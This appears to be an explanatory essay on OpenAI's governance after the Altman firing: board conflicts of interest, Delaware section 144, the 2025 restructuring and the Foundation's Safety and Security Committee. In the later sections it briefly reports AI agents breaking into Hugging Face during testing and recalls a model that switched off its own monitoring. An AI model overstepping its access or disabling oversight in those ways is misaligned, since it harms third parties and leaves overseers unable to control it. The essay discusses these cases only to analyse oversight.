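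The directors also lost Microsoft's goodwill by not giving reasons. Nadella testified that he asked for an explanation and never got a specific one, and he called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He had an interest in saying so, since Musk was suing Microsoft, alleging that it helped OpenAI betray its mission, and it suited Microsoft better to have the outcome blamed on incompetent directors than on a powerful investor. But the public record supports his claim that the board gave no specific explanation. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement was accurate, but that doesn't mean the announcement explained much.

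McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra). By the time the directors met the executives to defend themselves, many employees had already chosen a side.

Bad preparation was only part of the reason the decision did not hold. Brockman, Pachocki and others resigned within hours, before the board's silence had lasted long enough to matter much. Some staff would probably have followed Altman whatever the directors said.

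### Did the employees act for money?

When the board dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that the dismissal put the sale at risk, and later that the sale would go ahead after Altman's return. Many employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want him back, regardless of whether he had been honest.

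Some people signed the letter for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sarkari Forms reports that she believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Campbell testified for Musk's side and had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI's staff. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his shares, although his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

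A signature on the letter is also weak evidence of what a person thought. Once nearly all the staff had signed, anyone who had not was easy to notice, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

Money better explains why the employees' threat to leave was so strong than why they sided with Altman. If Microsoft had really matched the value of their OpenAI shares, they could have left without a large loss and would not have needed him back at OpenAI to be paid. The board had no comparable sum to offer, and a new chief executive could not guarantee that Thrive would still buy the employees' shares.

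### A mission that depended on the staff

McCauley told the court that she had believed OpenAI's nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Legally, it was. Investors could not vote the directors out, and those who considered suing had signed agreements that put the mission before profit. Nobody used a legal power to remove the four directors.

OpenAI's structure did not protect the board from a walkout. Through the nonprofit, the directors controlled OpenAI's name, models and contracts, but they needed researchers to improve the models and Microsoft's computers to run them. Nadella testified that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 (GeekWire), so the board may have had no other workforce to rely on.

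The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The remark became notorious among the staff, but it had a basis in the duties of a charity's directors, who owe their loyalty to its purpose and may have to let a subsidiary fail if it endangers that purpose.

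OpenAI's failure would not have stopped the work. The same researchers would have built similar models at Microsoft, for ordinary shareholders, and the nonprofit would have had no say. Microsoft's offer therefore made the directors' last threat, to let the company fail, almost worthless. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. He told the jury that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy the company, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt (Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026)).

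This dependence would have weakened even a well-prepared board in a dispute with a popular chief executive. But it does not explain why 97% of the staff signed, which probably had more to do with the directors' own mistakes. If half the researchers had been willing to stay, the board might have kept both Shear and a working company.

### What could a better prepared board have done?

Days before the vote, the directors could have asked Murati and one or two senior researchers whether they would support a new chief executive. No law prevented this, but asking risked exposing the plan. The directors needed all four of their votes, so Altman could have saved himself by changing one director's mind. Still, if Murati had refused, they would have known before voting that their plan did not work.

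The directors could have told Microsoft earlier at less risk. They signed the dismissal on 16 November, so a call to Nadella that evening could not have undone it, even if he had warned Altman at once. The call would have given them a night to answer his questions and ask him not to hire the staff. He might have refused, but he would have had less reason to think the board incompetent.

Giving reasons was harder, because a detailed accusation could have led to a defamation suit, which would have been slow and expensive even if the directors expected to win. The accusation could also have exposed Murati as a source while she was running the company. Sutskever, moreover, had not checked much of what she told him. But the directors knew some facts first-hand, such as how they had learned of ChatGPT's launch and who owned the Startup Fund. A few sentences about these would have given employees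 some of the board's reasons to consider without revealing a source.

Having a successor ready would have helped the board most. It reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and both declined. Directors can hardly approach well-known executives in secret. But the board could have asked its chief executive for an emergency succession plan without revealing that it was thinking of dismissing him, because many boards ask for one every year.

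The directors could also have waited until employees had sold their shares and had less to lose. That might have caused a legal problem, because Thrive could have argued that OpenAI let it buy shares at an $86 billion valuation while concealing a plan to dismiss the chief executive. Putting Altman on leave during an independent investigation would have avoided this problem. Employees would have found it harder to revolt over a few weeks' absence than over a dismissal, and the directors could have said truthfully that they would explain their decision when the investigation ended. Altman would still have had time to organise his supporters, as he did after the dismissal.

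## How are conflicts of interest handled?

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew little about his investments in other companies. Some of them thought this made it impossible to tell how he might profit from deals he struck for OpenAI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. Their successors adopted stricter conflict rules and created an audit committee, but OpenAI never published the details.

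A conflict of interest exists when a person who makes a decision for an organisation has another interest or duty that could influence it. Having a conflict is not misconduct. A company may well get its best price from a supplier that its chief executive partly owns, so the law regulates how the company approves such deals instead of banning them.

### The legal tools

A director with a conflict must disclose it, along with what he knows about the deal. He then usually recuses himself, staying out of the discussion and the vote. The other directors decide, or they give the decision to a committee with its own lawyers and bankers. If nobody free of the conflict has approved the deal, a court can examine whether the price and the way the parties reached the deal were fair.

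Section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law turns these steps into legal protection, which Delaware's legislature strengthened in March 2025. Under the old text, following the steps meant only that a deal was not void just because of the conflict. Under the new one, a court also may not award damages or other relief against a director or officer because of it, provided that one of three conditions holds:

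- Disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
- Disinterested stockholders approved it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal was fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

A disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. The board must know the facts, including any part the conflicted person played in proposing or negotiating the deal. If most of the directors have a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders who could approve a deal, so it has to rely on approval by disinterested directors or prove that the deal was fair.

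### A full duty to each company

Dual directors have a conflict even if they have no money at stake. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to write a study for Signal. They concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal, which offered $21. UOP's other directors recommended the offer without seeing the study. The $3 difference was worth about $17 million to UOP's minority stockholders.

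The Delaware Supreme Court found the deal unfair. It held that someone on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary owes each company the same undiluted duty, and that there is no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties. The two men could have stayed out of the matter entirely. The court added that the result might have been different if UOP had set up a committee of outside directors to bargain with Signal.

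Suppose OpenAI Group offers to buy back the Foundation's warrant for additional shares. The Foundation's bankers value the warrant at between $8 billion and $20 billion. For each extra $1 billion the company pays, the Foundation would gain about $780 million at the other stockholders' expense, because its 22% stake in the company would lose about $220 million in value. A director who sits on both boards would have a duty to seek the highest price for the Foundation and the lowest for the company.

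Most of the Foundation's directors would have this conflict, so section 144 would require a committee of at least two directors who don't have it. The Foundation has two directors with no vote at OpenAI Group, and has had that many only since September 2026. OpenAI Group would have more difficulty, because all of its directors also sit on the Foundation's board. A court might decide that a seat on the seller's board makes a director unfit to judge the price. OpenAI Group would then have to appoint outsiders, ask its other stockholders to vote, or prove that the price was fair.

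The two duties conflict most over money, and less over safety, where OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition of more than 60 organisations wants the Foundation to diversify its assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). A prudent charity might well agree, since nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in one stock. But a director of a company preparing to list its shares would not want its founding stockholder to start selling them.

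### Who sits on the two boards

The Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

| Director | Main role or background | Vote at OpenAI Group | Does OpenAI call the director independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Chief executive of Sierra, which makes AI agents | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes |
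| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank | Yes | Not stated on appointment |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, a bank | Yes | Not stated on appointment |
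| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | No, observer | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | No, observer | Not stated on appointment |

OpenAI seems to call directors "independent" if they do not work for it. Such directors may still have an interest in a particular deal or owe loyalty to an organization besides the charity. Six of the seven directors OpenAI calls independent also owe a duty to OpenAI Group.

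### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, and met that deadline about six weeks early. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation also appointed him to its Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

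A board observer can hear the discussion and ask questions. An observer generally owes no fiduciary duty to the company, so Christiano, as an observer, can be loyal to the charity alone. But the company can usually ask an observer to leave the room, for example when it takes legal advice.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. In that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so that he does not judge OpenAI or its competitors for the government while helping to oversee OpenAI. The Foundation did not announce a matching recusal for his work as a director, such as from discussions of how OpenAI should respond to CAISI. Christiano may also have confidential information about competitors' models from his earlier government work,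 which he would have to keep from his fellow directors.

OpenAI does not seem to have been looking for an uncritical director when it appointed Christiano to its board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

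### Should the boards overlap?

OpenAI says the overlap is meant to make the mission and commercial success advance together and to "avoid fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards also have a right to inspect OpenAI Group's records, which nonprofit-only directors lack. Shared membership makes decisions quicker as well. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, the same people could act for both organisations in a single meeting. Separate boards might disagree, and the Foundation could then get its way only by replacing OpenAI Group's directors during the emergency.

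When Taylor announced the restructuring, he wrote that the nonprofit's stake would grow in value as OpenAI succeeded as a company, and that the nonprofit would spend the money on its philanthropic work. This explains why a charity would want to own shares, but not why its directors should also run the company.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's two boards are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She compared OpenAI with the nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit in California in the 1990s. Those deals put the charitable money into new foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the insurers'. But those foundations were meant to give money away rather than supervise the insurers, so they needed less inside information than the OpenAI Foundation does.

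The more serious objection is that dual directors have to review their own work. If OpenAI Group's board approves a harmful contract, the Foundation's board is supposed to notice and step in, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors will already have voted on it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the restructuring, calls this a structural conflict of interest and considers adding one nonprofit-only director the bare minimum.

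The critics seem right that nine dual directors out of eleven is too many. Sharing information is a reason to have some dual directors, but not that many, particularly now that observers can attend the company's meetings. The two nonprofit-only directors are enough to form a committee for a particular deal, but the other nine can outvote them on the full board.

### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

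The most detailed evidence about directors' outside interests comes from an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that the holdings included $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. The list also included Reddit, but Altman had already sold his shares in it.

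Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, though he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His lack of a direct stake makes his outside holdings a bigger problem than they would be for most chief executives. If OpenAI overpays Helion for electricity, he gains as a Helion stockholder and loses very little through OpenAI. Listed companies usually try to prevent such conflicts by restricting a chief executive's outside investments and paying him largely in company shares.

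**Helion.** Altman testified that he first invested in Helion in 2015. In late 2022, he testified, he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched for the deal. Zilis, then a director, testified that the board knew about Altman's and Brockman's financial interests in Helion and that neither man voted. She still considered the deal an outlier because Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. OpenAI signed an agreement for future energy in 2024. Altman told the jury that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the agreement. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the two companies explored a larger deal.

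Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from an earlier $5.4 billion. If his stake had risen in proportion, it would have gone from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion on paper. He recused himself from the formal decision, but the House Oversight Committee (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that some employees avoided the Slack channel for discussing the investment because they feared their comments would end up in court.

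Altman disclosed his interest in Helion and stayed out of the votes, which is a better record than critics sometimes imply. But the case also shows a weakness of recusal, which is that the staff who assess a chief executive's proposal work for him and know what he wants. Section 144 lets a conflicted chief executive propose a deal if the directors know that he did so. Handing the matter to Brockman would not solve the problem, because the trial revealed that he owns part of Altman's family fund and has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed. Directors who want a frank opinion on a deal like this one would probably have to pay an outside adviser.

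Molo accused Altman of an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks for a content partnership that OpenAI and Reddit announced in May 2024. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when Reddit listed that year. He answered that other people were in the room with him, that the board was to approve any final terms, and that this was a "standard corporate recusal". The board's approval may have satisfied section 144, but a person who leads the negotiations has not recused himself in the ordinary sense, because he helps decide which terms reach the board.

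*OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that has a contract with OpenAI. Cerebras disclosed the contract when it applied to list its shares. OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity for more than $20 billion, and it lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. In return, OpenAI could receive about 10% of Cerebras, and Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) notes that it does not need to spend the full $20 billion to get a good part of that stake. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether any of the three shareholders abstained from decisions about the deal.

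Altman's shares in Cerebras were worth $3.2 million, which is unlikely to have swayed him, since Forbes estimates his fortune at $4 billion. D'Angelo's holding may matter more, whatever its size, because he is an outside director, and outside directors would normally judge a deal in which Altman had an interest.

### Companies run by other directors

Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards while running Sierra, a company he co-founded. OpenAI lists Sierra as a "Frontier Partner", and *OpenAI Report Card* includes this in what it calls a pattern of self-dealing. It gives no evidence that Sierra received special terms, so the charge is much weaker than the questions about Helion. But because Sierra sells AI agents, it has a lasting interest in what OpenAI charges for its models and which products OpenAI launches next. A single recusal can't deal with that, because these subjects come up at ordinary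 board meetings and Taylor would have to hand over the chair each time.

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, as OpenAI prepared for a stock market listing that could come in 2027. OpenAI has published accounts of how both men's banks use its models. When the OpenAI Foundation announced their appointments, it did not mention this or say which decisions they would stay out of.

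A director who works for a bank that buys software from OpenAI has a small conflict of interest in most matters and a significant one when the board discusses prices or customers' legal rights. The director would probably still count as independent under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, which allow yearly payments from a director's employer of up to $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. For BNY, a bank with revenue of roughly $20 billion, the limit would be about $400 million.

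OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, according to *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026). If it lists, US securities rules would require OpenAI to disclose deals above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. Stockholders would then learn more about conflicts, but they would also find it harder to sue over them, because section 144 gives a listed company's directors a strong presumption of being disinterested if they meet the stock exchange's test for independence.

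### OpenAI's reply

Altman has answered the accusations mainly by saying that he disclosed his interests and recused himself from key discussions. Tech Brew reports that his lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The reply is partly persuasive, because Molo proved that Altman held the stakes but did not show that OpenAI overpaid any of the nine companies.

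The reply is hard to check without the minutes or the conflict policy. On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for all its conflict policies since 2015 and for a briefing on the audit committee. Four days later ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before the listing. OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing the policy and a list of who abstained from each vote.

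### How the nonprofit's share was priced

The nonprofit's largest deal with parties connected to it was the 2025 restructuring. It exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. A smaller stake would have left more for Microsoft, other investors and staff. The nonprofit's directors approved the exchange. One of them, Altman, ran the business and needed the investors' money, and most of the others later became directors of OpenAI Group.

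OpenAI says that "independent financial advisors" advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. It does not name the advisers, publish their valuation or say whether Altman voted. Most of the directors were not executives, and a court would probably have treated them as disinterested. If they were also properly informed, section 144 would protect them, but that would not show that the price was right.

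An outside offer is one of the few public clues to what the nonprofit's assets were worth. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for them, including the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI was then planning to end that control and compensate the nonprofit with shares. Because a charity may not give up its assets for less than they are worth, a written offer made it harder for the board to accept a lower figure. Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board during Musk's 2022 bid (Fortune, 2025), answered that OpenAI was not for sale, and the board unanimously rejected the offer.

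The 26% stake that OpenAI's nonprofit received in October 2025 was worth about a third more than Musk's offer, but the offer equalled a larger share of the company when it was made. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so the offer equalled about 32% of the business. At October's valuation of $500 billion, that share would have been worth about $162 billion.

That gap of $32 billion does not prove that the nonprofit was underpaid. Musk's offer was for control as well as a claim on profits, and buyers usually pay extra for control, which the nonprofit kept. The offer may also have been an unreliable guide to price, since Musk owned a competitor and was already suing OpenAI, which later called the bid a sham. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reported that Musk's lawyers had accidentally opened the way to evidence about the bid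 that could hurt Musk at the trial.

Expert witnesses also disagreed about whether the exchange was fair. Schizer, testifying for Musk, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, and again in 2025, without adequately evaluating what it got in return. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters (2026). Coates has a point, because Schizer offered no figure for what the nonprofit should have received. But Schizer's complaint was mainly about how the board reached its decision, and OpenAI could rebut that most directly by releasing the advisers' work.

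Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson told Schizer that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job, Piedmont Exedra reports. Jackson's figure shows that the nonprofit is rich, but it could still have sold too cheaply.

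## What can OpenAI's nonprofit board do since the 2025 restructuring?

Before the 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation managed the business outright, so it could in principle decide anything from a model's release date to the price of a subscription. In the restructuring it kept specific rights over OpenAI Group, in addition to its shares, and OpenAI Group's board now decides everything else.

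Two documents set out most of what the board can do. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or California agreement, is a contract between the state and OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. The Delaware statement, issued the next day, records the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises them. The two sets of conditions are nearly the same, though their paragraph numbers differ. Some of the conditions also appear in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which binds the company and its stockholders directly.

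### Appointing and removing directors

Paragraph 2 of the California agreement gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but its "power and authority" to remove them is not described as "sole". The Delaware Department of Justice drew the same distinction. Transformer overlooked it and reported that the Foundation alone could do both.

Stockholders can also remove directors, so the Foundation does not have sole power to do so. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics' assessment of the final terms, the certificate of incorporation lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

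If every ordinary share carries one vote, the Foundation's 22% to 23% stake is too small to block a two-thirds vote to remove a director by itself. But Microsoft owns about 24%, so the other holders, with about 54%, would need Microsoft's support to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. Even with that support, they could remove at most three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

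Investors therefore cannot take over the board this way. They could still remove a director who kept delaying profitable releases, to deter other directors from doing the same, so the critics are right that the rule weakens the Foundation's control somewhat. The Foundation can remove a director more easily, by a vote of its own board.

A bigger weakness is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues. Not For Private Gain argues that if such directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares do little except strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft. The group cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. That motive would not by itself discredit the shares, since a board devoted to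 the mission would also want protection from a hostile buyer.

The Foundation cannot dismiss OpenAI's chief executive directly. That power belongs to OpenAI Group's board, whose October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The rule became public through Schizer, Musk's expert witness. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI Group now has eight non-employee directors, so a dismissal needs six votes and three directors can block it. The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, when all three outside directors voted against him, but it would protect him if the board were divided.

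The Foundation could get around the bylaw by replacing the directors who refused. If its own board decides by simple majority, replacing them would take six votes, at least four from dual directors.

### Decisions that need the Foundation's consent

Paragraph 7 of the California agreement lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
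- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission
- sell its material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and other deals that hand over control
- issue more Class N shares
- create new stock that votes on the election of directors, with some exceptions for its Class B shares
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares

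These consent requirements prevent investors from escaping the Foundation's control by merging OpenAI Group into another company or rewriting its certificate. But they do not help the Foundation direct the business. OpenAI Group can borrow billions of dollars, double its prices or sign a military contract without the Foundation's consent, unless the decision counts as a matter of safety or security.

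The consents last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and under paragraph 2 its board decides whether to give up those shares. The directors could therefore vote to end the charity's control, but they would have to justify doing so as serving the charity's purpose.

Paragraph 4 requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. An attorney in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate, and it is not. If OpenAI Group broke this promise, the Foundation's main recourse would be to replace the company's directors.

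### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 of the California agreement requires directors to consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. OpenAI Group's certificate contains this rule, which replaces the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation.

In the earlier example of a model that might help someone make a pathogen, a three-month delay would cost $600 million. OpenAI Group's directors could not count that sum as a loss to stockholders. They could still argue that an early release served the mission because the money would pay for safety research or keep OpenAI ahead of less careful competitors. A director who wants to release a model can usually find such a reason. The rule is probably more useful to a director who wants to wait, because investors cannot complain that she ignored their returns.

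The rule also excludes the Foundation's own financial interest as a stockholder. This partly answers the concern in Not For Private Gain that the Foundation's warrant for additional shares gives it a reason to favour speed over caution. That incentive exists but is weak for any single release, because the payout depends on the share price after 15 years, which a delay of a few months would hardly change.

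The larger problem is that neither attorney general defined "safety and security issues" in their conditions. The term clearly covers testing a model for dangerous abilities, but it may not cover lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI treated its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon as a safety decision or a commercial one. If managers call a decision commercial and nobody on the board objects, the ordinary balancing duty applies and directors must again consider stockholders' profits.

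### The claim on staff and technology

Part-time directors need expert help to use any of these powers. Under paragraph 13 of the California agreement, OpenAI Group must provide this help free of charge. The Foundation can call on the company's employees, research, models and tools as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A contract called the Support and Services Agreement is supposed to contain the details, and OpenAI Group cannot end it without the Foundation's written consent.

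On paper, this is one of the Foundation's strongest rights. Its board could ask for ten engineers to repeat a safety test, and OpenAI Group could not refuse just because they were busy with a product. The right also partly makes up for a limit in Delaware law, which does not let directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board inspect the company's records. But the engineers would still depend on the company for their careers, and the Foundation has to know what to ask for.

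The Foundation may not have used this right much for oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence in September that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to supervising the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". His answer is fair about research, but the Foundation is supposed to check whether OpenAI Group ensures safety, and a grantmaking staff cannot do that.

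### The Safety and Security Committee

On 15 September 2024, all of the nonprofit's directors signed a resolution that gave the committee its authority and asked it to oversee safety and security in the development and deployment of models. Paragraph 9 of the California agreement keeps the committee at the Foundation, so OpenAI cannot move it to the company's board. The paragraph also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

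"Effective" could mean that OpenAI Group cannot release a model until the committee agrees, so a launch would have to wait if the committee had not yet met or wanted more data. It could also mean that the company may release a model unless the committee objects, so a launch would go ahead if nobody had told the committee about a problem. The agreement adds only that the right should match the practice before the restructuring, which OpenAI has not fully described.

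Paragraph 11 clearly lets the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets those thresholds itself in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release. The committee can therefore stop a model because of a danger the framework does not cover, or because it thinks a threshold is too high, and managers cannot overcome its objection just by pointing out that the model passed. Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays.

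Paragraph 11 is less clear about the committee's authority before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had proposed releasing them. The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, so it can probably demand safeguards for training and testing. But the agreement does not expressly let it halt a training run.

Paragraph 10 is meant to keep the committee informed. The committee's chair, Kolter, must not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he may attend all meetings of that board and its committees. He also receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, and anything else it shares with them about AI safety and security. This gives him nearly the same access as a director, without a duty to investors. He has no such right to material that never reaches the board, such as a tester's memo. The paragraph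 covers only the chair. Christiano, the other nonprofit-only director, attends as an observer, but the California agreement does not guarantee him the same papers.

### How a release should reach the committee

The published terms and Not For Private Gain's description of the Preparedness Framework suggest roughly this path for a new model. The Safety Advisory Group is a body inside the company.

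| Step | Who acts | Where the committee depends on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Evaluation staff, sometimes with outside testers | Staff must choose suitable tests and report unexpected results |
| Compare the results with the thresholds and judge the safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | The group must pass on doubts and disagreements as well as its conclusion |
| Propose a release | Executives | They must recognise a safety decision and send it to the committee |
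| Review the evidence | Safety and Security Committee | Executives supply the papers and answer questions |
| Approve, require safeguards or halt | Safety and Security Committee | No dependence, if the committee knows the relevant facts |
| Release and monitor | Company staff | They must carry out the conditions and report later incidents |

The committee makes the final decision on a release, but company staff decide most of what it hears beforehand. In the earlier example, a tester needed six weeks to learn why a model had switched off its own monitoring. The committee could give her that time even if the model had passed every threshold, but it would have no reason to if her request was no longer in the summaries by the time executives proposed the release.

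OpenAI may never propose releasing a model that it uses only internally. Its Preparedness Framework covers internal use, but the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, mostly covers models offered to outsiders. OpenAI faces fines under California law if it violates this narrower framework. If the company relied on that framework alone, a dangerous internal model could stay off the committee's agenda until something went wrong.

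The committee could depend less on managers by using paragraph 13 to get its own analysts. It could also ask for automatic notice whenever a model crossed a threshold or a member of the Safety Advisory Group dissented. Both would work better than waiting for an executive to decide that a matter was serious enough to report.

### Documents that OpenAI has not published

The California agreement and OpenAI Group's certificate are public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed several documents that were not public, including the 2024 resolution on the committee's authority, the contract establishing its approval right, the Support and Services Agreement and the details of the conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI has also not disclosed the full terms of the Foundation's warrant.

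Outsiders would need these documents to learn which decisions count as safety and security, and whether a release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. California's attorney general is supposed to receive the approval contract and can then check its terms, but the public, whom the Foundation exists to benefit, cannot. OpenAI may have good reason to withhold passages that describe security measures, but it should not withhold any definition of the committee's authority.

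### Is this still control?

In May 2025, OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control and also become a significant shareholder (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI describes the final structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", but its page on the subject does not compare the structure with any competitor's.

Jennings said that after a review of more than a year, she had secured the nonprofit's control, its access to technology and a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis advised her office during the review.

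Not For Private Gain agrees with her that the result is a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control, and considers the committee's approval right the most important change. But it calls the new powers a significant downgrade from the old ones and considers the restructuring as a whole contrary to OpenAI's mission. These judgements are compatible because the attorneys general mostly compared the result with OpenAI's first proposal, while the critics also compared it with what the nonprofit used to have.

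OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Transformer reports that under the 2025 deal, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models ran through 2032 and included any human-level system. The Foundation can still stop a release for safety reasons, but it no longer has a general right to decide how the company uses AGI.

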